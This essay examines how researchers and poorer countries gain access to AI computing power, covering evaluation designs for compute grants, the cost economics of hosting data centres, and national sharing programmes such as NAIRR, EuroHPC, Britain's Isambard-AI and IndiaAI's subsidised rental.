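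Selection can also make compute look more valuable than it is. People with ideas that need large models try hardest to get GPUs, and they move to the universities and companies that have them. Because GPUs suit their work, they probably get more out of them than a randomly chosen researcher would. Gelles and colleagues add that heavy users would be the most eager to apply for new public compute, so a programme open to everyone might widen the gap between heavy users and other researchers.

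Need may therefore be high even when few researchers complain, and heavy use doesn't show that more compute would help everyone equally. The selection problem doesn't prove that there is a large hidden need either. Finding out requires changing how much compute researchers get for reasons unrelated to their ability or choice of topic.

### A test at the cut-off

Allocation programmes already come close to doing this. Suppose a committee scores applications for GPU time from 0 to 100 and has enough for those that score 70 or more. Applicants who score 71 will generally be very similar to those who score 69, since a different reviewer could easily have reversed their order, but only the first group gets the compute. If the two groups' later research differs by more than the small difference in scores would predict, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression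 discontinuity design. None of the studies of papers and citations above uses one.

Some unsuccessful applicants will find GPUs elsewhere, and some winners won't use all their time. The evaluator therefore has to record how much compute both groups used, then divide the difference in results by the difference in use. Suppose that winners near the line used 30,000 more GPU-hours than the applicants just below it and published 0.3 more papers each:

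0.3 papers ÷ 30,000 GPU-hours = 0.1 papers per 10,000 GPU-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, that would be one extra paper for every $200,000 of compute. A funder could compare this with what the same money would achieve if spent on salaries or data collection.

The design works only if reviewers score applications before they know the cutoff, since otherwise they may raise a favourite's score to clear it. It also measures the combined effect of everything that comes with the award, which may include help from engineers as well as GPUs, and other money attracted by the programme's prestige.

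Numbers are the biggest practical obstacle. Citation percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, which gives them a standard deviation of about 29 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 points, the size of the link that Chen and colleagues found, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an evaluator would need in each group about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 29² ÷ 3.5² ≈ 1,100 papers

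All of these papers would have to come from applicants near the cutoff, and a real evaluation would need more of them, because papers by the same person tend to do similarly well. A small programme could not collect that many in a few years. It could more easily detect effects that appear sooner and may be larger, such as effects on whether applicants finished the proposed project, moved to a new topic or released a model that others use.

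A lottery would give a clearer answer. Reviewers would accept the best applications, reject the weakest and draw lots among the many in between. Chance alone would decide which of those got the compute, and the evaluator could use every application in the draw instead of only those near the cutoff score. The lottery would also be fairly easy to defend to applicants who lost, since reviewers can rarely tell an application that scores 69 from one that scores 71 with any confidence.

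Both designs leave out people who never apply, and a shortage of computing power may have changed their plans the most. To include them, a programme could choose departments at random and offer every researcher there a basic allocation without a full application. It could offer a second random group the same value in cash and give a third group nothing until the following year. If the second group spent its money on staff or data and did as well as the first, that would be good evidence for putting skills and data before hardware. If researchers in the first group began projects they had never thought of proposing, that would be the best evidence so far of a hidden need for computing power.

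## Whether poorer countries can host AI computing at a competitive cost

A country that wants more computing power can build a data centre at home, share one with its neighbours or rent from abroad. Some governments with cheap electricity also hope to sell computing to foreigners. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), Michael Lokshin of the World Bank examined whether they could, using the first formal trade model of compute, which covers 85 countries. Lokshin found that several developing countries could produce compute as cheaply as anyone but could sell hardly any of it to rich countries.

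### What a GPU-hour costs to produce

In Lokshin's model, the cost of producing compute has three parts: hardware, electricity and the data centre itself. A simplified formula for one GPU-hour is:

c = P ÷ (8,760 × L) + k × e + B ÷ (8,760 × T)

Here c is the cost in dollars, P is the price of the GPU and L is its working life in years. A year has 8,760 hours. The GPU and its share of the servers and cooling draw k kilowatts, and e is the price of a kilowatt-hour. B is the GPU's share of the cost of the building, which lasts T years. The formula assumes for now that the GPU is always busy and that there is no interest.

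Suppose the GPU costs $25,000 and lasts three years, draws 1.4 kilowatts at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and takes up $12,000 worth of a building that lasts 20 years. Then:

$0.95 + $0.07 + $0.07 = $1.09 per GPU-hour

Hardware makes up 87 per cent of this cost, close to Lokshin's figure of roughly 90 per cent. GPUs cost much the same everywhere, and even free electricity would save only 6 per cent. This is why Lokshin finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. If owners keep their chips for five years, hardware falls to 57 cents an hour, or 80 per cent of the total, and cheap electricity makes more difference.

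Lokshin contrasts this with the outsourcing of software and other IT services. Wages are the main cost in those industries, and they vary far more between countries than the cost of compute does. A poor country selling compute therefore starts with a much smaller cost advantage than one selling IT services.

He also ranks countries by what it costs to supply their electricity, because many governments sell it for less. A data centre that exports computing made with subsidised power passes the subsidy on to foreign customers, so it can look competitive while the country loses money.

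### Delay and distrust

What matters to a buyer is the cost of computing once it has crossed a border. In simplified form:

d = c × (1 + t) × (1 + s)

Here d is the effective cost of a GPU-hour to a particular buyer, t is a penalty for network delay and s is a penalty for distrust. Economists call a penalty like t an "iceberg" cost, as if part of the shipment had melted on the way. Lokshin applies t to inference but not to training, which can run anywhere. He calls s a "sovereignty premium". It depends on both the buyer's country and the host country, so a German bank might attach a large premium to computing in Kyrgyzstan while a Kazakh bank might attach none.

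Suppose a GPU-hour costs $1.15 at home and $1.00 abroad, a difference within Lokshin's range. With a distrust premium of 10 per cent, the foreign GPU-hour effectively costs $1.10, so training still moves abroad. If inference also incurs a delay penalty of 5 per cent, its effective cost abroad rises to about $1.16, so the buyer keeps it at home. With a distrust premium of 20 per cent, both training and inference stay at home.

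In Lokshin's results, distrust among buyers in OECD countries removes nearly all the export potential of low-cost producers. This is hard to check against sales, because distrust has no market price and few developing countries have exported much AI computing. But costs differ so little that even a modest premium for distrust would erase the advantage, so the conclusion doesn't depend on an extreme assumption. Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* that a country's advantage in cloud services depends on its institutions and risks as well as its resources.

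The ranking of individual countries is less certain. Lokshin compiled electricity prices for about 20 countries by hand, estimated installed capacity from market reports, and included a score he assigned himself in his index of grid reliability (*Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, 2026). Small errors in such data could easily reorder countries whose costs differ by only a few per cent.

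### Kyrgyzstan and Malaysia

Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and has attracted almost no foreign investment to build more. Based on the power estimates in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), that capacity could run about 2,200 to 3,300 H100s if it were used for nothing else. Armenia, another small former Soviet republic, is installing 50,000 GPUs.

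Cheap power isn't enough if the service is unreliable. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan together have only 15 data centres with Tier III certification, which means that staff can maintain the equipment without shutting the site down. Even so, DataVolt has committed more than €4.6 billion to data centres in Uzbekistan, and a Shanghai company is putting $3.5 billion into a GPU centre there. Chinese customers may well attach a smaller distrust premium to Central Asia than the OECD buyers in Lokshin's model do.

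Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most data-centre investment among developing economies, although they are in the middle of Lokshin's cost ranking. All three have customers close by. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* describes how Malaysian data centres can serve Singapore, where land and power are scarce and expensive. India and Brazil have huge numbers of internet users. Their success therefore doesn't prove that rich-country buyers trust them more. A lack of local customers may explain Kyrgyzstan's 5 megawatts just as well as distrust does.

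Investors look for reliable power, good connections, predictable rules, land, permits and finance, according to *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026) from IFC, the World Bank's arm for private investment. The World Bank's *Data as a Commodity* calls cheap energy or growing demand a "latent" advantage when a country hasn't turned it into investment.

A delay in opening a data centre can cost more than a large rise in electricity prices. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. A year's delay would cost an American site $543 million over its life, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost it $441 million. India ranked fifth, ahead of Australia, France, Germany, South Korea and Britain, and would rank second if it could open data centres a year sooner.

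That is encouraging for India, but the model assumes that a hyperscaler pays for the project out of its own cash flow. A local company would usually have to borrow, and lenders in poorer countries charge higher interest rates.

### Expensive loans and idle chips

Lokshin estimates that a cost of capital ten percentage points higher adds about $0.29 to each GPU-hour. That is the gap he considers between hyperscalers from OECD countries and locally financed operators in developing ones. It is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the top 20 producers. The figure is easy to check for a $25,000 GPU:

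$25,000 × 0.10 = $2,500 a year

$2,500 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $0.29 per GPU-hour

This simple calculation applies interest to the full price every year. If the operator instead repaid the loan in equal instalments over five years, the difference between interest rates of 10 and 20 per cent would be about $0.20 per GPU-hour. The difference would again be $0.29 if servers and networking raised the investment to $36,000 per GPU. In both cases, the higher interest rate adds more to the operator's costs than cheap electricity saves.

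Interest is also due when the chips are idle. If the GPU works only 40 per cent of the time, the same $2,500 falls on 3,504 hours:

$2,500 ÷ (8,760 × 0.4) ≈ $0.71 per GPU-hour used

Low utilisation raises the other fixed costs in the same way. The next table uses the earlier assumptions about the chip, electricity and building, and adds a yearly cost of capital on the price of the GPU:

| Share of time in use | Cost per hour used, 8% cost of capital | Cost per hour used, 18% cost of capital |
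|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.63 | $1.99 |
| 40% | $3.19 | $3.90 |

These figures leave out staff and maintenance. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the price of renting an H100 at $2.40 an hour on the spot market, where customers buy whatever capacity is free. To match that price, the operator with cheap finance must keep its chips busy 54 per cent of the time, and the one with expensive finance 66 per cent. If the chips last five years instead of three, those shares fall to 37 and 49 per cent.

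Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, which promotes AI in the public interest, warned of this risk at the New Delhi meeting in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch, he worried that many countries would get data centres and then not use them. He said some existing ones were already "white elephants", running nowhere near full capacity. He gave no figures, but he plausibly attributed the low use to a lack of local data and of AI that people want to use.

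Shikoh Gitau, who spoke at the same meeting, had seen something similar when she worked on digital projects at the African Development Bank. The bank would buy ordinary computers and find three years later that nobody had switched them on. She expects the same to happen to GPUs in countries that lack the electricity, staff and data to use them.

Low utilisation can also keep a data centre's prices too high to attract customers. At 40 per cent utilisation and an 18 per cent cost of capital, the operator has to charge $3.90 to cover its costs. Customers who can rent abroad for $2.40 stay away, which leaves more chips idle and raises the break-even price further. The World Economic Forum reports that many data-centre operators have underused racks and disappointing returns, and points to uncertain demand and the high cost of GPU access. A city can therefore have idle chips while researchers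 there can't afford computing.

### Building, sharing or renting

Suppose a country needs 350,400 GPU-hours a year. It could buy 100 GPUs and use them 40 per cent of the time. It could also join four neighbours that have the same needs but different busy periods. Together they could manage with 250 GPUs, in use 80 per cent of the time. With an 18 per cent cost of capital for both data centres, the options compare as follows:

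| Option | Cost per hour used | Yearly cost to the country | Main practical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at home | $3.90 | $1.37 million | Idle chips; staff and reliable power for a small site |
| Share a regional site | $1.99 | $0.70 million | Agreement on data rules and on who goes first |
| Rent abroad | $2.40 | $0.84 million | Payment in dollars; prices and supply can change |

Sharing saves $670,000 a year compared with building alone. Cutting the cost of capital at home to 8 per cent would save only $250,000, so a small country gains more from keeping its chips in use than from borrowing cheaply. The advantage of sharing over renting is much less secure, because the five countries together would save about $720,000 a year and would have to use that to pay for staff and maintenance, which the rental price already includes. Rental prices would have to rise by more than 60 per cent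 before building alone became cheaper than renting.

Countries can share computing for AI training even when they are far apart. Shaun Seow, the head of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, told the New Delhi meeting that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical for India and Indonesia to share computing, but his objection applies at most to live services.

*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) modelled how far countries could avoid delays in building data centres by putting them where power is available. Halving the permitted network delay from 100 to 50 milliseconds raised the share of capacity still delayed by only about 3 per cent. The benefits depended much more on whether governments would allow data to be sent, and data centres to be built, abroad. Seow raised this obstacle too, since many countries require companies to process certain data at home. For example, a regional data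 centre can't serve a hospital whose government forbids it to send records there.

Moving data also costs money. *DICOMPUTE* offers a simple test: on transfer costs alone, it is cheaper to keep a job local only if

D × b > K

where D is the amount of data, b is the price of moving each unit of it and K is the extra cost of local computing. Suppose a hospital has 100 terabytes of scans and pays 5 cents per gigabyte to send them abroad, or $5,000 in total. If the job takes 50,000 GPU-hours and local computing costs 29 cents more per hour, staying at home adds $14,500. The hospital saves money by sending the scans abroad, though it may have good reasons of privacy or law not to.

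### Benefits that a trade model misses

A trade model mainly measures whether a country can sell computing at a profit, but a government may want a data centre for other reasons. The country in the example would pay about $530,000 a year more to build than to rent, but it would get machines that a foreign supplier can't switch off and some local experience of running them.

*Data Centers* (2026), a study centred on Brazil, argues that the benefits of a data centre can reach users throughout the country. Brazil's data-protection law doesn't generally require companies to store data in Brazil, but it sets conditions for sending personal data abroad. Domestic data centres make some of those transfers unnecessary, though they don't guarantee that a company obeys the rest of the law.

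The skills that engineers gain by running a local cluster are harder to value. These engineers may later start companies or teach, but the cost of a GPU-hour doesn't reflect those benefits. However, a data centre employs few people once it is running. The essay *What can poor countries sell in the AI age* examines several ways for poor countries to earn money from AI and argues that none is likely to employ enough people in work at which they become steadily more productive. Factories helped earlier exporters grow rich by providing such work on a large scale.

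Most of the money may also leave the country. In the earlier example, 95 cents of every $1.09 goes on hardware, which a poor country has to import. A thousand GPUs running all year would bring in only about $1.2 million for electricity and buildings, plus wages and taxes. If a foreign company owns the site, the profit goes abroad too. Because compute is easy to trade across borders, the World Bank advises governments to weigh the costs and benefits of attracting data centres given their own circumstances.

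### What an alliance could make cheaper

An alliance could reduce several of the costs that make poorer countries uncompetitive, though it can't lower the price of GPUs much. One tool is a loan guarantee, in which a development bank or a richer government promises to repay the lender if the data centre can't. If the guarantee cut the extra cost of capital from ten percentage points to four, it would save 17 cents per GPU-hour at full utilisation and 43 cents at 40 per cent. The guarantor takes on the lender's risk, so it would lose money if the data centre were used too little to repay the loan.

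A promise to buy computing time would reduce that risk. If universities, hospitals and companies committed in advance to enough hours to raise utilisation from 40 to 80 per cent, the cost with expensive finance would fall from $3.90 to $1.99. Lenders might also charge less interest once they could see signed contracts. But members might promise to buy more than they can use and end up paying for idle chips. They could limit this danger by renting first and committing only to the number of hours they have used. Seow suggested pooling demand to get better prices from cloud companies. Pooling would also produce a record of those hours.

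Shared data rules would make a regional site more useful. Members could agree to treat it as domestic for most purposes and set common security standards, with a court or arbitrator to enforce them. Customers further away may also want technical protection. IFP, an American think tank, wants American companies to use confidential computing hardware to reassure foreign customers, and a Kenyan or Kyrgyz data centre could do the same for American customers.

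An alliance can do little about other obstacles. Lokshin lists stable regulation, credible power contracts and political alignment with buyers among the conditions for exporting, and each depends mainly on the host government. But the distrust he found was among buyers in OECD countries. A regional alliance could start by selling to its own members, who may trust the host more and would at least have a say in how it runs the site.

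## What national sharing programmes have delivered

National programmes have given thousands of researchers and students free or cheap computing power. It is hard to tell how much this improved their research, because most programmes publish the number of projects they supported but little about what would have happened without the programmes. The American National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) comes closest to the cross-sector alliance its supporters imagined, with public supercomputers, donated cloud credits and a common application process. New York, California, the European Union, Britain and India have each chosen a different mix of owners and funders.

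### The American pilot

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot version of NAIRR, and NSF opened it in January 2024. The order didn't provide the $2.6 billion that the national task force had proposed. NSF instead asked other agencies and companies to contribute what they already had. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration backed NAIRR in its AI Action Plan that July. The pilot has continued past its planned end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

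Thirteen other federal agencies take part, but only a few supply computing. The Department of Energy offered time on Summit, an older supercomputer that it retired in November 2024, and on machines for testing unusual AI chips. The National Institutes of Health opened its computing and data platforms. Most of the others gave advice or data, such as NASA's datasets and the Department of Agriculture's farm census.

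NSF lists 28 partners outside government. Their contributions vary enormously:

| Partner | Contribution to the pilot |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits |
| Datavant | $2.6 million in software and staff time for linking health records privately |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million in online notebooks and cloud services for 20,000 students |
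| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in access to its models, partly for colleges that serve minorities |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours to help train a scientific model |
| Amazon | Credits for at least 20 research projects |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change |

The contributions with a stated dollar value total about $57 million, 87 per cent of it from NVIDIA and Microsoft. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing about every half day. The total leaves out gifts that the partners described only in hours or projects, including one of a million GPU-hours, worth about $2 million at $2 an hour. It may also overstate the donors' costs, since a cloud company gives up less than the list price when it lends chips it could not otherwise have rented out.

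The government's own machines are modest by industry standards. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five federally supported systems that had 1,360 GPUs of the H100's generation between them in January 2026. The largest were Vista in Texas, with 608, and DeltaAI in Illinois, with 456. Applicants could also ask for time on about 900 A100s and 1,200 older or smaller GPUs. The 1,360 newest GPUs amount to less than a thousandth of what OpenAI was using in December 2025, and NAIRR shares some of these machines with other national programmes.

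Donated computing can quickly become unavailable. The same list marks the clouds of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause", which left new applicants with Microsoft, Voltage Park, and IBM and its partners for commercial cloud computing. A pause may only mean that researchers had used up what a company promised. But NVIDIA's cloud was the largest single donation in the pilot, and a researcher who had built a project around it would have had to apply for something else.

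### How a researcher applies

Teams can apply with any project that has an AI component if they work through an eligible organisation in the United States. Researchers don't need American citizenship to use most of the machines. They write up to three pages on the scientific goal, the computing and support they need, and the team's experience. At least two reviewers read each proposal, usually within a monthly cycle.

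A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the approved projects to machines. It may offer a different machine or fewer hours than the researcher asked for, because the reviewers suggested it or because the machine is full. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners, which helps those who plan to study the partners' products. Winners hear within three months, wait one to three weeks for an account, and have 12 months to use their time. They must report on their progress and make their results openly available.

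This is far less work than applying for a research grant. The hard part is calculating how many GPU-hours the project needs, which Dahan and colleagues list among the common reasons for failure. A researcher who has never used a large cluster can't easily do this, and reviewers also look for a team that has worked at a similar scale before. Both requirements guard against waste, but they favour people who already have access to computing power.

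NAIRR has added a smaller award that partly solves this problem. Researchers can apply through an online form for up to three months on one machine, and a decision takes about two weeks. They can then use the results of their test runs to supply the numbers for a full application. Researchers aiming for a particular conference may still miss its deadline, since the small award, the full review and the account set-up could together take more than six months.

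Teachers apply in much the same way, and their courses need surprisingly little. Dahan and colleagues give the example of a class of 150 students, each of whom uses a GPU for ten hours a week during a two-week final project:

150 students × 10 hours × 2 weeks = 3,000 hours

Each student needs about half of an A100, so the class uses 1,500 full GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $20 per student. A programme could support many such courses for the price of one large research project, if each course has someone to help students when their code doesn't run. NAIRR expects the instructor or a teaching assistant to do this.

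### Nine hundred teams

The pilot grew quickly. It made more than 150 awards in its first year, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, and by September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 research projects. Allen and Taufer count about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years, which is compatible with NSF's figure because theirs includes people who used NAIRR for teaching.

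Nine hundred in two and a half years is 360 a year. If those teams had the 1,360 newest federal GPUs all to themselves, each would have on average:

1,360 GPUs ÷ 360 teams ≈ 3.8 GPUs for a year

That is almost exactly what the typical academic in the 2024 survey could already use. The average leaves out cloud credits, older chips and the other users of the federal machines, so the true figure could be higher or lower. It also doesn't show the large differences between projects, since a team may need 64 GPUs for three weeks and none for the rest of the year. Still, NAIRR at its present size can roughly double the computing power of a few hundred ordinary research groups, though it can't give many of them a cluster as large as the ones Princeton and Texas A&M have bought.

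NSF also points out that the pilot has reached all 50 states. A programme with 900 awards could reach every state while giving 850 of them to the richest universities in a few states and spreading the other 50 across the rest. Better measures of reach would be the number of users who had no other access to GPUs and the number from colleges with little research money.

### What the operations centre pays for

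In September 2026 NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award totals $35 million over five years, according to the San Diego center's announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). Some reports mistakenly give $35 million as the yearly sum.

The centre will build a single website for finding and requesting resources, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply them, and take over some tasks from the pilot's temporary teams. It will also train users, answer their questions and run a forum for reporting problems. This will be useful, especially for universities with few computing specialists. But the award funds organisation and support, so the GPUs will still have to come from federal machines and private partners.

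Even if the centre spent its whole $7 million a year renting GPUs at $2 an hour, it would get only 3.5 million GPU-hours, equal to about 400 GPUs running constantly. The original task force had planned $55–65 million a year for the operating body alone, roughly eight or nine times as much, and a much larger sum for the computing itself. The call for proposals that led to the award, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, described a "lean" organisation that might take on more later if money allowed.

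NSF has not set out a clear computing budget for NAIRR in 2026. In the AI chapter of its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF promises to move the programme beyond the pilot stage but gives no separate sum for it, and lists even its total AI spending for the 2026 financial year as "TBD". Older figures give an upper limit. NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds most of the shared machines, made awards worth $249 million in the 2025 financial year (NSF, 2026). That money also supported many projects outside NAIRR.

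The outlook for next year is worse. NSF requested $655 million for AI in the 2027 financial year, down 32 per cent from $965 million in 2025. The agency's whole discretionary budget would fall by nearly 55 per cent from its 2026 level, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). Congress decides the final amount and may well reject cuts on that scale, but until then a university can't count on NAIRR when deciding whether to hire a professor who needs it.

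The CREATE AI Act would have made NAIRR permanent, and in 2024 members of Congress discussed giving the programme $400–500 million a year for six years under the bill. It had support from both parties and from 78 companies, universities and other institutions, but it didn't pass in that Congress. NAIRR's computing has since depended on NSF's ordinary budget and on whatever partners choose to give.

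In August 2026 NSF announced a related $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, which state governments, universities, companies and foundations will run together. If the hubs spent all of the money on clusters at the price Texas A&M is paying, they could buy about 1,700 GPUs, which would more than double the number of the newest federal chips available through NAIRR. They will buy fewer, because they also have to train staff.

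*Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* announced $400 million over four years for 20 "Programmable Cloud Labs". Despite the name, these are automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, not data centres that rent out GPUs. They may increase demand for computing, since a laboratory that runs experiments day and night produces a lot of data to analyse.

The Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a national supercomputing project in Texas, will probably do more for NAIRR's users. Dan Stanzione, the Texas centre's director, expects it to provide the computing and data infrastructure that NAIRR's largest projects need. The facility has its own construction budget, for which NSF requested $81 million in 2027.

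### Who uses the national machines

NAIRR is too new to have a long record of who benefits, but older national programmes offer some evidence. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-active group, made up about 71 per cent of users of national research computers. They used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer.

The two percentages are close together. Dividing each group's share of the time by its share of the users gives:

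R1 universities: 75 ÷ 71 ≈ 1.06

All other institutions: 25 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.86

An average R1 user took only about 23 per cent more computing time than an average user elsewhere. Use is concentrated at R1 institutions mainly because few people at other institutions use the machines at all, so a cap on hours per project would do little to change it.

Eligibility rules aren't the obstacle either. ACCESS, the NSF programme that now allocates time on these machines, accepts applications in any field of study from any researcher or educator based in the United States, from graduate students up. Applicants don't need an existing grant, and ACCESS approves small requests quickly. More than 2,000 institutions have used the programme.

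Some concentration is to be expected, since R1 universities employ many of the people who do computational research. Their 71 per cent share should be compared with their share of researchers who could make good use of a large machine, which nobody seems to have measured. If that second share were also 71 per cent, access would be equal. But both counts would leave out researchers who have shaped their work around a lack of computing.

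In the 2025 financial year, NSF funded 20 per cent of proposals from all universities and colleges, 24 per cent of those from EPSCoR states, which have historically won little of its money, and 17 per cent of those from "emerging research institutions". These figures cover research grants, not computing time, but they suggest that a high rejection rate is not the main obstacle to funding in EPSCoR states. A national computing programme may therefore gain more by helping people to apply than by changing how it selects applications.

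NAIRR's operations centre has money for that kind of help. Its start could be awkward, because the current award for ACCESS, NSF's older allocation system, ends in 2027, and NSF will have to reorganise that system while it builds the new one. Small colleges without a computing specialist are the most likely to lose track of where to apply.

### New York and California

Under the original plan for Empire AI, New York's consortium, the state would pay about two-thirds of the cost, and the founding universities and private donors would contribute more than $125 million. Kantrowitz's *Universities, Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research, Fight for Change* reports that the first machine, at the University at Buffalo, had 96 H100 GPUs. Researchers at New York University had submitted 19 requests to use it by the time it ran its first jobs in 2024, and some were already using it to detect deepfakes.

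The consortium's first machine has only 96 GPUs for six founding members, two of which are large public university systems. An equal division would give each member 16, and the State University of New York would have to share its 16 among 64 campuses, so the members depend on needing the machine at different times. In 2025 the consortium approved a larger second machine, called Beta, and more universities have joined.

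Empire AI serves only its members, so a researcher at a small private college outside the consortium can't use it, even though taxes paid by the college and its students help fund it. This restriction gives universities a reason to contribute, but it also means the state is mostly adding to the computing power of institutions such as Columbia and Cornell, which were already among the better equipped. The members could offset this by reserving some time for outsiders. The University of South Carolina does something similar within its own campus, where others can use machines when their owners don't need them.

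California has a legal framework for a shared machine but no machine yet. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on AI safety, provides for a consortium to design a public cloud called CalCompute and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The law prefers a site within the University of California, which could accept private donations for the project. The consortium's work depends on funding from the legislature, and the law itself does not fund any GPUs, so CalCompute has no users, prices or results to judge.

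New York and California took different risks. New York committed large sums before it had much experience running a shared AI cluster, but a foundation's gift gave researchers computing power they could use within months. California will have a more carefully considered plan, for chips that may be two generations newer, but its researchers have had to find computing power elsewhere in the meantime.

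### Europe's shared supercomputers

Europe has delivered more publicly owned computing than NAIRR. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) has bought and run supercomputers since 2018. In 2024 its members were the EU, 32 European countries and three private partners. The EU budget pays half the cost and the participating countries pay the rest, according to *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), a briefing for the Ada Lovelace Institute.

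EuroHPC reserves half of its computing time for researchers across the EU, and the participating countries decide who gets the rest. A country therefore has a reason to contribute even when its scientists don't win many of the open competitions. Research projects pay nothing but have to publish their results.

Finland's LUMI supercomputer has 11,912 GPUs, and Germany's JUPITER, which opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation. That is more than 17 times as many chips of that generation as the federal systems on NAIRR's list had in January 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates Europe's lead, because the list leaves out the US Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, which have their own application systems. JUPITER also spends part of its time on climate models and other scientific simulations.

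Owning a large supercomputer doesn't automatically help people who work on AI. Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts on public computing, and heard that most researchers and start-ups mainly need a small group of GPUs at short notice, with suitable software and someone to advise them. Traditional supercomputing centres have served scientists who can describe a large simulation in advance and wait their turn, which a start-up trying out ideas can't do.

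The EU's answer is the "AI factory", which adds AI specialists, data services and training to a supercomputer and gives start-ups and smaller companies easier access. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19. They are at very different stages, since some began with machines already running and others had to wait for new ones. The number of factories is therefore a poor guide to how many GPUs a company can use today.

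Europe's gigafactories are still being planned, so they don't yet count as results. Each would have around 100,000 advanced AI chips, four times as many as JUPITER, and could train very large models. Private investors would provide much of the money. Each site would also need paying customers, which may leave universities less computing time than they get on the older machines.

The European Court of Auditors examines the finances of EuroHPC and the EU's other joint undertakings every year. These audits can show that EuroHPC recorded its spending properly and followed the rules, but not whether a chemist with 50,000 GPU-hours discovered more than a similar chemist without them.

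### Britain's free hours

In Britain's AI Research Resource, the state buys the machines and universities run them. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA GPUs and came fully into service in July 2025. The GPUs could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if they ran constantly.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, awards the time in fixed sizes. The smallest route described here, called Gateway, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to UKRI. A separate competition, Innovator, offered between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours over six months and closed in January 2026, according to UKRI. The next table converts the awards into chips running day and night:

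| Award | Equivalent in constant use | Value at $2 per GPU-hour | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, 10,000 hours | 4.6 GPUs for three months | $20,000 | Teach a new language to a model with 8 billion parameters about 29 times |
| Innovator, 50,000 hours | 11 GPUs for six months | $100,000 | Test many versions of a small model |
| Innovator, 150,000 hours | 34 GPUs for six months | $300,000 | Train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5 trillion tokens |

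Gateway is open to British businesses of any size, charities and research organisations. Companies can use it for feasibility studies and product development, but only research organisations can use it for fundamental research. Gateway is open to a wider group than NAIRR, which mainly serves academics and educators, and it could help a small firm that has no research grant. As a result, some of the public benefit also goes to private owners. Davies and Vipra call this risk "value capture" and found that few programmes ask companies for a share of later profits in return.

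Because the awards are fixed, applicants know roughly what they can get before they design a project, and reviewers spend less time arguing about hours than they would if everyone asked for a different amount. The short time limit stops people from holding GPUs they don't need, but a university that has to recruit someone first could lose most of a three-month award.

State ownership has also exposed British researchers to changes of government. In 2024 a new government cancelled a much larger supercomputer, which Davies and Vipra estimate would have cost about £900 million. The following year it promised up to £750 million for a new machine in Edinburgh. The reversal suggests that national hardware plans depend on continued government funding, even when no foreign company can switch the machine off.

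### India's subsidised rental

India's government has mostly subsidised access to privately owned GPUs rather than buying its own. Companies register to rent out their chips through the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for approved users. Davies and Vipra put the subsidy budget at $600 million. They say the programme is intended for start-ups, companies and universities, and that its rules prohibit reselling the subsidised hours.

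By late 2025 companies had offered about 38,000 GPUs, and users paid around 65 rupees (roughly 75 cents) an hour. If the subsidy covered the full 40 per cent, the owner would receive about 108 rupees ($1.25) an hour. That is well below the $2 used for an H100 elsewhere in these examples, though some chips in the Indian pool are slower.

The 38,000 is a count of chips that companies have made available, so it can't be compared directly with JUPITER's 24,000, which are all in one working machine. The Indian chips are spread over many sites, and nobody can combine them for one large training run. Some may also serve other customers when no approved user wants them. The number of hours users have rented would better measure what the programme has delivered.

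The design protects the government against a problem that has hurt data centres elsewhere. It pays only for hours that somebody uses, while the private owner carries the cost of idle chips. If all 38,000 GPUs were busy with subsidised work throughout the year, the government's share would be about:

38,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $0.50 ≈ $166 million

The $600 million would then last about three and a half years, or seven if the chips were busy only half the time. A government that bought the same number of GPUs would have spent most of the money before anyone used them.

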